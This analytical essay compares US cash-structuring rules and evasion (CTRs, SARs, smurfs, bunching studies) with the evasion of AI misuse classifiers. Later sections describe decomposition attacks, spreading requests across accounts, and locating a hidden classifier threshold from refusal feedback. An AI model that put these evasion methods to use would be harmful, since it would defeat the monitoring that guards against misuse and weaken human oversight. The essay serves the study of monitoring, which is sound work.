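# Bank structuring as a precedent for evading AI misuse classifiers

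## What bank monitoring and AI misuse monitoring have in common

Structuring means splitting a transaction, usually in cash, into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a person with $27,000 in cash who wants to avoid a report might make three deposits of $9,000. Banks and regulators have spent decades responding to this. Companies that sell access to AI models now face what looks like a similar problem. They run automatic filters that score users' requests and block those that score too high, and a user can try to break a forbidden task into pieces that each score low. Whether evasion of these filters, and the response to it, will follow the same course as in banking depends on how similar the two kinds of monitoring are.

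### From a deposit to a report

Banks monitor cash because of money laundering. FinCEN's *What is money laundering?* describes it as disguising assets so that criminals can use them without exposing the crime that produced them. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports. The proceeds have to enter the legitimate financial system somewhere, and two kinds of report cover that point of entry.

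The eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a bank to file a currency transaction report (CTR) for each deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. A neighbouring rule, the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, addresses the most obvious way to avoid a report, which is to split the cash into smaller transactions. A bank must treat cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. The total covers all the bank's domestic branches, and weekend deposits count toward the next business day. But the total resets each day, and it leaves out transactions that the bank doesn't know are connected.

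Banks must use judgment in deciding when to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners from the regulators' joint council (FFIEC), describes the requirements under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). A bank must file a SAR when transactions total $5,000 or more and it has reason to suspect money laundering, an attempt to evade the act, or activity that makes no sense for that customer. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and even the fact that no SAR exists is confidential.

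Suspected structuring is one ground for filing a SAR. The legal definition of structuring, which FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) repeats, covers cash transactions of any amount, at any number of institutions, over any number of days, by one person or several, provided the purpose is to evade a CTR. A deposit close to $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a SAR, which seems right, since many honest shops probably take in $9,000 on a busy Saturday.

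A bank investigates a deposit before it files a SAR. A teller notices something odd, or software raises an alert. An investigator then compares the account records with what the bank knows about the customer and passes the findings to a person or committee with the authority to decide whether to file. If the activity does look suspicious, the bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. FFIEC says this period starts when a review has found real grounds for suspicion, not when software flags a transaction. Software can also flag legitimate activity, such as an inheritance or a house sale.

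Monitoring software varies in complexity. FFIEC describes basic manual systems that filter on one rule, such as cash above $10,000, and rule-based systems that apply many overlapping rules, with criteria that differ by customer group. "Intelligent" systems adapt, comparing a customer's activity with past behaviour and with a peer group. In FFIEC's example of a crude filter failing, a bank finds that its filter for structuring reacts only to daily cash above $10,000, the amount that structuring customers deliberately stay below. Better filters use lower thresholds and longer periods, for instance to catch repeated small deposits that add up to a substantial sum within a couple of weeks.

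FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in that year. Investigators mostly use these reports as an archive to search, and less often to start a case. At the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, 11.7% of new investigations started from a bank report. Of those, 89.3% started from a SAR and 9.2% from a CTR, although banks file more than four CTRs for every SAR. The comparison is imperfect because a SAR is by design a report about somebody suspicious, but it suggests that a cash amount is of little use to an investigator without the facts around it. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering raising the dollar thresholds for both reports, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

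### From a request to a score

AI companies train their models to decline harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around that training, so many services add a misuse classifier as a second layer. The classifier scores requests to the model or its answers for harmful use, and blocks or flags those that score above a threshold.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a misuse monitor by three choices: which part of a conversation it takes as input, at which messages it computes a score, and how it turns the input into a score. The paper's monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10 and flag a conversation at the first message where the score reaches a threshold. The operator sets that threshold according to how many wrong flags human reviewers can check.

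That makes the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor wrongly flags, as important as the share of harmful cases it catches. Because misuse is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful (an invented figure), a classifier that catches 90 of them with a false-positive rate of 1% also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real case. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the ceiling that Pramod and colleagues set in their benchmark, it would wrongly flag almost 100,000 requests.

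Monitors also differ in how many things they measure and whether they use earlier requests. A single-feature monitor bases its decision on one measured quantity, such as a cash amount, a keyword match, or the score from one linear probe, which is a low-compute classifier that calculates a weighted sum of an AI model's internal activations. A stateless monitor judges each transaction or request alone, while a stateful one also uses earlier ones. These two properties are easy to confuse, but any combination is possible. For example, a bank monitor that tracks only the running total of one customer's cash for the day is both stateful and single-feature.

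Monitors need memory because a user can split a forbidden task into requests that are each acceptable alone and then combine the answers, which is called decomposition. Pramod and colleagues define it as a harmful aim *h* and a series of requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together achieve *h*, though no single request does. A stateless monitor can't catch this, however accurate it is, because each request is acceptable by itself. A stateful monitor might catch it, but only if it groups the right requests together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires some signal for grouping them. Such a signal is called linkage, meaning evidence that separate accounts or transactions belong to the same actor. The aggregation rule for cash also requires linkage, since it applies only where the bank knows that the deposits are by or on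 behalf of one person.

### The parts side by side

| Part of the system | Bank | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Amount of cash | Classifier score |
| Unit of activity | Deposit or withdrawal | Request or answer |
| Actor on record | Customer | User account |
| Response above the threshold | Report to FinCEN | Refusal or flag |
| Person who checks | Bank investigator | Human reviewer |
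| Evasion by splitting | Structuring | Decomposition |
| Evasion by spreading | Smurfs | Several accounts |

(A smurf is a person who makes small deposits on behalf of someone else so that the deposits look unconnected.)

The comparison holds for most rows, but two of them obscure real differences. Three deposits of $4,000 add up to $12,000, which is clearly over the reporting threshold. Misuse scores can't be added this way, because ten requests that each score 1 are usually ten harmless requests, not the equivalent of one request that scores 10. A stateful AI monitor therefore has to judge what a set of answers would let somebody do, which is much harder than adding up deposits.

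Banks also respond differently from AI services. A bank normally accepts the deposit and reports it afterwards, and if the report is a SAR, the customer doesn't know about it. When an AI service refuses a request, it stops the act and the user finds out at once.

### Six predictions

If banking is a useful precedent, what happened to cash reporting should also happen to AI misuse classifiers. This gives six predictions. We can now test each one with existing evidence and say beforehand what would count against it.

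1. Evaders will gather just under the line. Depositors have a reason to do so: every trip to the bank costs time, so the largest amount that escapes a report is the most convenient. The AI equivalent would be a crowd of requests that score slightly below the threshold. Splitting does work in tests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) used questions that weak models without safety training found hard and that strong, safety-trained models refused, and its decomposition attack got more out of the models than earlier methods while staying hidden from detectors that check one prompt at a time. But an innocent question costs no more to send than a borderline one. If the pieces turn out to score far below the threshold, there is no crowd for a monitor to find, and the prediction fails in its literal form even though the evasion succeeds.

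2. Monitors will start adding up over time. Banks total cash over a day for CTRs and look for patterns over weeks for SARs, so AI services should move from stateless to stateful monitors. In August 2026 most had not, according to Sun and colleagues. If services stay where they are despite knowing about decomposition, that would count against the prediction. So would tests in which a monitor with memory catches no more than one without, at the same false-positive rate.

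3. Evaders will spread over many identities. Once a bank adds up one customer's deposits, the obvious remedy is more customers. For AI the question is partly whether anyone needs to bother: if documented misuse keeps coming from single accounts, the pressure that produced smurfs is missing. The prediction would also weaken if services found some form of linkage that evaders could not shake off. Sun and colleagues give reason to doubt that this will be easy. None of the ten policies they tested could stop attacks from fresh, indistinguishable identities within a tight limit on denied requests.

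4. Monitors will move to many features and to networks. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) traces this path in research on bank monitoring, from threshold alerts to machine learning and then to graphs, which represent accounts and the payments between them. The attraction is that a payment can look ordinary alone and suspicious among others, as *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) puts it. AI services would follow by using ensembles (several classifiers whose scores are combined into one decision) and by comparing accounts with one another. The awkward result for this prediction would be one good classifier that takes in a whole conversation and does as well as any ensemble. AI monitoring would then have skipped a stage that banks went through.

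5. False alarms will grow. Banks filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. In a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of CTRs and that about 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry. Neither number is a false-positive rate. A CTR accuses nobody, an unopened report may prove useful in a later search, and the 4% comes from a 2018 study by a banking trade group with an interest in filing less. They do show a system that produces far more reports than anyone acts on. For AI, the evidence against would be false-positive rates that fall while classifiers catch at least as much misuse as before.

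6. Evasion itself will bring penalties. Structuring is a crime in the United States even if the cash is honest, because the offence lies in dodging the report. An AI company would be doing something similar if it closed an account for splitting up a task to get past a classifier, although no single request broke a rule. A legislature could go further and make such evasion an offence. If companies and lawmakers punish only the harmful use, the prediction is wrong. There is a practical obstacle too, since the banking offence turns on purpose, and it is hard to prove purpose from a string of ordinary questions.

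## The $10,000 reporting rule and how deposits were split to avoid it

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to give investigators a record of large cash transactions. The act left the reporting threshold to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. The threshold is still $10,000, but the rules around it have changed a good deal, partly because people kept finding ways to stay below it.

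### Weak compliance, then smurfs

The rule had little effect at first. Opponents challenged the act in court as a breach of privacy. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, but compliance stayed weak until the 1980s. The rule also left out smaller deposits. A teller who thought a $6,000 deposit looked wrong could alert the government only by calling law enforcement.

Better compliance with the reporting rule gave launderers a reason to evade it. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) reports that by the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large transactions into smaller ones to avoid being reported. The people who carried the cash became known as smurfs, after the comic-book characters, who are small and numerous. In the simplest scheme, one person makes small deposits over a long period. Larger schemes use networks of low-level recruits, some of whom don't know they are laundering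 money.

An early example reached a federal appeals court in *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983). The defendant and a companion had gone from bank to bank with about $185,000 in cash and bought some twenty cashier's checks, which are drawn on a bank's own funds and so are nearly as good as cash and much easier to move. Each check was for less than $10,000, about $9,000 on average, so anyone who looked at one purchase at a time would have found nothing to report.

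Congress made structuring itself a crime in 1986, and the Treasury introduced the same-day aggregation rule a year later. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) followed after Congress authorised them in 1992. GAO notes that the Treasury did little after that to reduce the older currency transaction report (CTR) requirements, so banks have run both systems.

### Five deposits of $9,000

Someone with $45,000 in cash might pay it into one account in five deposits of $9,000. Whether the bank has to report anything depends on when the deposits arrive and on the period over which the bank adds them up.

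| When the deposits arrive | Each deposit alone | Total per business day | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five on Monday | Nothing | Report on $45,000 | Flag at $45,000 |
| One each on Saturday, Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday | Nothing | Report on $18,000 for Monday | Flag at $45,000 |
| One each weekday | Nothing | Nothing | Flag at $45,000 |
| One a week for five weeks | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

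The last column uses a $10,000 limit for comparison. No US rule requires a currency transaction report on a weekly total, although banks' own software often adds up deposits over weeks.

A rule that checks each deposit separately misses money split into deposits too small to report, even if they all arrive on the same day. Adding up deposits over a business day catches those same-day deposits. It also catches deposits split between Saturday and Monday, because weekend deposits count toward Monday's total. A daily total still misses someone who makes one deposit each weekday. A weekly total catches that too, but it misses deposits spread over five weeks.

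Adding up deposits over a longer period slows structuring but doesn't prevent it. With a limit of $10,000 per business day, one person can deposit about $2.5 million a year at one bank without triggering a CTR (250 business days at $10,000). A weekly limit of $10,000 reduces that to $520,000. The lower limit hardly matters to someone with $45,000, but a drug ring that takes in millions would have to recruit more people or use more banks, which costs money and creates witnesses.

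The longer period also catches more honest customers. A corner shop that deposits $2,100 every weekday stays far below the daily limit, but its weekly total is $10,500. To avoid catching such shops, a bank would have to raise the weekly limit, and evaders could then deposit more each week without exceeding it.

Regulators kept the one-day period for CTRs and left deposits split over several days to SARs. FinCEN's 2005 ruling *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* deals with a customer who deposits cash on several days in amounts such as $9,900 to avoid a CTR. The bank does not add those deposits together for a CTR, but it should report them as suspicious if they meet the dollar threshold for a SAR.

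Totaling deposits is harder than the example suggests, because the example has only one depositor and one account. Banks must total cash both by the person who benefits from it and by the person who carries it in, who may not be a customer. Some of the banks GAO interviewed recorded the carrier's identity for every transaction, and one large bank did so from $500 upwards, but three large banks didn't collect it for transactions below $10,000. A courier who deposited $9,000 into each of several customers' accounts could easily escape notice at those three banks.

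Adding transactions together can also produce reports too big to use. One large bank told GAO about CTRs with more than 750 parties, and officials at some law enforcement agencies said such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money hard to trace. GAO recommended simpler and clearer rules for aggregation, and FinCEN agreed.

### Deposits just under the limit as evidence

Splitting deposits to stay under the $10,000 limit leaves a pattern in the amounts. If nobody cared about the limit, deposits of $9,900 would be about as common as deposits of $10,100, apart from the effect of people preferring round numbers. Finding far more of the first than the second suggests that people are deliberately staying under the limit. A deposit just small enough to avoid a currency transaction report (CTR) can therefore be a reason to look more closely.

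Many law enforcement officials told GAO that currency transaction reports (CTRs) are valuable partly because criminals who try to avoid them do things that are reported another way. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring on suspicious activity reports (SARs) in each fiscal year from 2019 through 2023. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study of ten years of SARs, similarly argues that when launderers lost a plausible reason for depositing cash, they had to split more of it into deposits below $10,000, which set off red flags.

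Honest customers produce the same pattern. A restaurant that takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it every weekday has the same record as the third row of the table. Other customers do avoid the report, but only because they dislike giving out personal details. Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers who seem uncomfortable with the questions cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. Because that may count as structuring, the bank has to file a SAR. Deposit amounts alone therefore can't distinguish these customers from criminals.

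Under the October 2025 answers from FinCEN and the banking regulators, a series of deposits near the limit requires a SAR only if the bank has reason to suspect evasion, so five deposits of $9,000 from the restaurant need no SAR. The bank would need to file one if the same deposits came from someone who first tried to deposit $45,000, heard about the report and came back with smaller amounts.

The answers did not change the law. Banks must still run programmes that can detect structuring, and they may keep automated alerts for cash just under the limit. But a bank that checks an alert and finds an ordinary business need not investigate further or record why it didn't file a report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a law firm's summary, connects the change to remarks by Treasury Under Secretary Hurley, who called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate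 businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

### Do people really gather under a limit?

The first of the six predictions was that evaders' transactions will cluster just under the limit. Economists measure this with a method called bunching estimation. They draw a histogram of transaction sizes, leave out the part near the limit and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many transactions would have been near the limit if the limit had no effect, and any surplus just below it is a sign of avoidance. The method can't show whether a particular transaction was criminal.

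The clearest positive result comes from cryptocurrency. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, collected trades from 22 exchanges between July and early September 2020. Countries were then adopting an international standard that requires exchanges to check the identity of customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries applied that threshold, others required checks on every customer, and others had no rule yet. Trades bunched below $1,000 or its equivalent only in the first group, where customers could avoid the check by trading $990 instead of $1,010.

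On Coinmetro in Estonia, where the limit applied, there were about six extra bitcoin trades for every one expected in the €100 below the limit. Nershi interprets the paper's figure of 58.8 as nearly 59 times more trades than predicted, but the formula divides the surplus across the whole €100 by the number expected in an average €10 slice. On Binance US, which had to check everybody, the same formula gave 0.04, or practically no surplus.

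Coinmetro was an extreme case. For all the exchanges with a limit, Nershi's estimates were mostly between about two and eight, which by the same arithmetic means roughly 20% to 80% more trades than expected. Trades between yen and the cryptocurrency ether didn't bunch below the limit.

The British Virgin Islands introduced the limit on July 10, in the middle of the study. Nershi looked at trades within a $500 band around it and compared the islands' exchanges with unregulated ones. Relative to the comparison group, the share of trades in the last $10 below the limit rose by 7.6 percentage points for bitcoin and 3.4 points for ether. There was no similar rise below $500 or $1,500, so a preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the change. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because it had only nine days of data from before the limit was introduced, and bitcoin trades were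 already bunching by then.

The check these customers avoided is free, and a customer who passes it once can make trades of any size afterwards. People who rearrange their trades to avoid such a small nuisance presumably want to stay anonymous, though plenty of law-abiding people want that too. The exchanges had a duty to look for risks of this kind and act on them, yet the bunching persisted, and Nershi could find it from outside the exchanges, using public data.

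Buyers of US property hardly reacted to a similar reporting threshold. In January 2016 FinCEN announced its first geographic targeting orders for real estate, which are renewable orders that impose extra reporting on businesses in a named area for up to 180 days. Title insurers in Manhattan and Miami-Dade County had to identify the real owners of any company that bought a home without a mortgage for more than a set price. FinCEN extended the orders to another twenty counties by 2018 and lowered the price thresholds.

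Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, examined millions of property sales from 2014 to 2019. They found no lasting change in the number, total value or share of all-cash purchases by companies. Prices did not cluster just below the reporting thresholds, and buyers did not switch to trusts, which the reporting orders did not cover. An earlier study reported that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70%, but Collin and colleagues argue that it had probably misclassified the buyers.

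The lack of bunching around the reporting threshold is informative because the same data do show bunching elsewhere. Collin and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that New York sale prices bunch around the points where property transaction taxes change. They think the difference is more likely to come from weak orders than from too little dirty money going into expensive homes to show up in county totals. Insurers may have complied only in part, and nobody had publicly linked a seizure or a criminal investigation to the data collected under the orders. A buyer who adjusts a price to avoid tax is certain to save money, but gains nothing by avoiding a report that nobody would act on. A house purchase is also much harder to split into smaller transactions than a cash deposit.

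A Danish study found no bunching either, but the limits it examined were secret. Spar Nord, a bank with about 440,000 clients, reviews transactions above certain confidential amounts. Jensen and colleagues, one of whom works at the bank, tested whether those amounts had leaked to launderers. They examined about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, all from 2019, and found no statistically significant surplus below the limits. The bank later dropped one of the limits. If customers had been staying below it, some of their transactions should then have moved above it, but a statistical test found no clear change (p = 0.26).

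The researchers tested how small a leak the method could detect by planting split transactions in simulated data. When they split 0.5% of transactions, every version of the test detected it. When they split 0.1%, the test missed it in the smaller dataset and detected it in the larger one under two of three settings. In the smaller dataset, 0.1% is about 50 transactions, so a handful of launderers with inside information could have gone undetected.

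Three studies of such different markets can't establish a general law, but they narrow the first prediction. Amounts should cluster just below a reporting limit only when people know the limit, have some reason to care about the report, and can easily change the amount. US cash deposits meet those conditions unusually well because the limit is famous, investigators use the reports, and anybody can divide a stack of banknotes.

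### The border orders

In March 2025, FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* required certain money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of more than $200, instead of the usual $10,000. Money services businesses include firms that send money abroad, cash checks or change currency. The order covered 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California. More than a million people lived in them, according to the law firm McDermott's *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO*, and some of these ZIP codes were surrounded by others that the order did not cover.

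Because the reporting requirement covered only some ZIP codes, it was easy to avoid. Fox Business' *Federal judge rejects Trump admin's move to monitor border financial transactions* quotes a federal judge who noted that Yarbrough Drive in El Paso divides a covered ZIP code from a nearly identical uncovered one. A cartel member "could simply cross Yarbrough Drive" to avoid the report. The judge thought that innocent businesses on the covered side would also lose honest customers who did not want to give personal information for a small transaction.

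This argument is about what people could do, and it doesn't count how many did it. But it suggests a reaction that a bunching study might miss. A customer who crosses the street to avoid the rule can keep the amount the same, so the covered side loses the transaction without any clustering just under the $200 limit.

Several businesses challenged the order in court. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that Esperanza Gomez Escobar and her small company, Novedades y Servicios, sued in April 2025. The federal appeals court for the western states later upheld an injunction in that case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, two Texas businesses also sued in May 2025, claiming among other things that the order violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

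In September 2025 FinCEN reissued the order with a reporting threshold of $1,000. *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* reported that FinCEN aimed to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses and extended the requirement from scattered ZIP codes to entire counties. The wider area should also make it harder to avoid the report by walking to a business outside it, though customers can still split their transactions.

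The area covered has kept changing. FinCEN's March 2026 *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* covered twelve counties in Arizona, Texas and New Mexico, plus some ZIP codes in California. Its September 2026 order of the same title covers only listed ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico and runs until March 1, 2027. Both orders keep the $1,000 limit and exempt businesses that a court has shielded from the original order. In both, FinCEN also encourages businesses to file voluntary SARs on customers who try to evade the $1,000 limit, so it evidently expects some customers to split transactions to stay under that limit too.

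### The limit in late 2026

The national limit was still $10,000 in September 2026, when the Treasury was considering a higher one. Inflation cut the limit's real value by about 86% between 1972 and 2023, based on GAO's calculation that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. As a result, a rule meant for exceptional amounts of cash now also covers ordinary purchases, such as a used car.

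GAO estimates that raising the threshold from $10,000 to $20,000 would have cut the number of CTRs in fiscal year 2023 by 65%. A threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

Banks have the most obvious case for raising the $10,000 threshold, since they pay for the reports and investigators never open most of them. Six of the 13 banks and credit unions that GAO interviewed suggested a threshold between $15,000 and $30,000, and two wanted $100,000 or more. A higher threshold might also reduce the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) about structuring. Most of the think tanks and privacy groups that GAO interviewed also favoured an increase. They object to a growing government database of lawful transactions, and one pointed out that the reports most burden communities that rely on cash, such as people with low incomes or without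 legal status.

In a GAO survey of law enforcement agencies, which 60% of them answered, an estimated 76% thought that raising the $10,000 limit would hurt their ability to fight crime, and 52% thought that lowering it would help. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security said that a higher limit could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the limit, presumably because the current one is so well known. Tax investigators said that a CTR may name the person who brought in cash for a business when the bank's own records don't.

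Data on which currency transaction reports (CTRs) investigators open partly support each side. In fiscal year 2023, agencies were modestly more likely to open larger reports. They accessed 3.4% of the CTRs above $50,000 that banks and other businesses had filed over the previous decade, compared with 2.2% of those below that amount. But because there are so many small reports, agencies still opened more CTRs of $20,000 or less than CTRs above $20,000.

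GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, either by raising the limit or by exempting more low-risk businesses. FinCEN agreed, but the Treasury missed a January 2022 deadline from Congress to finish a review of the limit and had still not reported in July 2024.

SARs could fill part of the gap. About 60% of the agencies in the survey said they could have worked about as efficiently from SARs on structuring as from CTRs. But banks file those SARs because depositors split their cash to stay under the limit. If the limit rose to $20,000, the depositor with $45,000 would need three deposits instead of five. If it rose to $73,000, the depositor could put in the whole sum at once without triggering a CTR or needing to split it. FinCEN would then receive a record only if the bank found the cash suspicious for some other reason.

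## Known limits, hidden limits and what a refusal reveals

Depositors can stay just under $10,000 because they know both the limit and how much cash they have. Someone trying to get a harmful request past an AI classifier usually knows neither the threshold nor the request's score. Customers of Spar Nord, the Danish bank, don't know its confidential review limits either, and Jensen and colleagues found no significant surplus of transactions below those limits. But a bank customer may never learn that a transaction set off a review, while an AI user often learns within seconds that a request was blocked. With enough tries, the user might work out roughly where the hidden threshold lies.

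### How a company sets the threshold

A company usually chooses a threshold by deciding what share of harmless conversations it can tolerate flagging by mistake. It runs the classifier on conversations it knows are harmless and picks a threshold that only that share of them reaches.

In this invented example, a company has 20 harmless conversations, with the four highest scores being 0.41, 0.52, 0.64 and 0.81. It also has five harmful conversations, which score 0.30, 0.58, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.95. If the company accepts false flags on 5% of harmless conversations, or one in 20, it can set the threshold at 0.65.

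| False flags the company accepts | Threshold | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 5 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 5 |

The 0.65 threshold applies only to this classifier. If the company retrains it, the same conversations will get different scores and the company will have to choose a new threshold. A user who hears that the company accepts 5% false flags still doesn't know the threshold, because it depends on how other people's conversations scored.

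Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used this method for a classifier that reads the internal activations of an AI model called Beam. They set one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's output, so that the classifier flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. It flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in a separate test set. It also flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions, about ten times the rate for 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56%).

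A classifier has a threshold, and a request can score just under it. Deliberately staying just under it is much harder than doing the same with a cash deposit, because a depositor can count the money, while a user would have to run the classifier to know a request's score. If the model and the classifier stay on the company's servers, outsiders can't run the classifier themselves and can only send requests and see what happens.

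### What the evader learns, and when

A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) must hide the report from the customer. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC explained how far this secrecy goes in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, issued on September 2, 2026. They had asked for ideas on payment fraud the year before, and some respondents wanted to know what banks could tell a customer during a fraud investigation. The agencies give three reasons for secrecy: disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file.

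A bank may not reveal a SAR or anything that would show that one exists, but it may discuss the facts behind it, including the dates, amounts and parties. It may ask where money came from, reject a deposit over suspected fraud, or tell customers that it is closing their accounts because of suspicious activity. The agencies admit that a reasonable person who knows the rules might deduce from such facts that the bank has filed a SAR, but they don't count that as a disclosure. The agencies' statement changed no legal requirement, so banks could already do all of this.

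A launderer therefore gets some feedback. When a bank asks where $9,000 in cash came from, that is a hint of suspicion, although banks ask honest customers the same thing. An account closure is a stronger hint, but it may come after dozens of deposits and may not show which ones looked suspicious.

AI services are usually quicker and more specific. Anthropic's developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, describes a refusal signal that the developer's software receives, with a category and an explanation, when a classifier stops an answer partway through. In an earlier version of the guide, the signal came with no further message. Microsoft also names the category that triggered a block, according to its *Default safety policies*. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a setting that holds back the whole answer until a check is complete, so a user whose request fails the check sees no text.

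| Response | What the person can learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bank files a SAR | Nothing directly from the bank | Perhaps never |
| Bank closes the account | The bank suspects something | Possibly after many deposits |
| AI service blocks a request | This request reached the threshold, and often in which category | At once |
| AI service suspends the account | The company objects to something in the account's history | Possibly after many requests |

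AI services can also respond more like banks. For suspected cyber misuse, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a user's access after human review and warnings. The user learns less from this than from a block on each request, because the decision may rest on many requests.

### Finding a hidden line by trial

Immediate feedback makes it easy to find a hidden limit on a single quantity. Suppose a bank kept its cash limit secret, but a light came on whenever a deposit exceeded it. A depositor who knew that the limit was between $0 and $16,384 could try the midpoint, rule out half the range, and repeat. After 14 deposits the range would be $1 wide, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Without the light, the depositor would learn nothing from the deposits. A refusal gives the user a signal like the light, whereas a SAR gives the depositor none.

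A message has many features, so finding the line between blocked and allowed messages takes more work. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how a spammer could find it for a simple type of filter. The filter multiplies each feature of a message *x*, such as the presence of a word, by a weight from a list *w*, and blocks the message if the total, *w·x*, exceeds a threshold *T*. The spammer knows the features but not the weights or the threshold, and can only see which messages get through.

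The spammer can succeed without reconstructing the whole filter, by finding a message that passes and differs as little as possible from the intended one. Lowd and Meek count each change as a loss to the spammer, because changing words makes a sales pitch less effective. This could also explain why AI misuse might gather just under a threshold. A user who has to tone down a harmful request may get a less useful answer with every change, and so has a reason to stop as soon as the request passes.

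Lowd and Meek proved that the search is manageable for filters of this kind. If the features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter, and the number of tries grows only polynomially with the number of features. If each feature is either present or absent and every change counts equally, the spammer can find a message that evades the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

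They then simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, each set to block 10% of legitimate mail. The median number of tries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on the list of words the spammer could use, and the longest run took almost 6.5 million. More than half the successful runs ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost. But in 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the search could not start because no permitted change to the message altered the filter's decision.

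These filters were much simpler than current AI classifiers. The attack was also easier because the filter never changed, it classified the same message the same way every time, and the spammer could keep trying without losing the test account. Lowd and Meek left open how well the attack would work against a noisy filter or one that its operator often retrains.

Many tests of classifiers give the attacker no feedback. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had already got past Beam's own safeguards. Their classifier reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27% to 0.56%. Because the attackers had never received feedback from the classifier, the result doesn't show how well it would work against people who learn from refusals.

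### A launderer who learns from frozen accounts

Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model the same kind of learning in banking. Their launderer can't see SARs but can see which accounts the authorities freeze, and estimates the threshold as the lowest score of any frozen account. If the frozen accounts scored 0.91, 0.70 and 0.56, the estimate is 0.56. If the true threshold is 0.50, an account that scores 0.55 still gets frozen and lowers the estimate to 0.55.

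This helps the launderer a lot, because real launderers don't see their accounts' scores. They would have to guess from the transactions which accounts looked worst to the bank.

In the model, the launderer then decides how much to change by weighing the value of the laundered money against the cost of adapting and the probability of detection times the penalty. In the simulation, the launderer could split transactions by a factor *α* and reduce their frequency to a fraction *β* of the original, at a cost of (*α* − 1)² + (1 − *β*)², which rises more steeply as the changes get larger.

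Ni and colleagues trained a detector on eight days of synthetic bank data and let the launderer adapt during the next two. Against a fixed threshold of 0.5, the launderer split transactions by a factor of 2.3 and cut their frequency to 65%, at a cost of 1.81. The detector's score on a standard measure that combines precision with the share of illicit cases found fell by 13.7%. Under the researchers' own system, which gives banks credit for early and accurate warnings, the launderer hardly adapted, at a cost of 0.05, and the score fell by only 1.2%.

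This is some evidence that a fixed threshold encourages evasion, but it doesn't show that hiding the threshold prevents it. The better system differed mainly in how it rewarded banks for early warnings. Two days of simulated adaptation also can't show what experienced launderers would do over a year.

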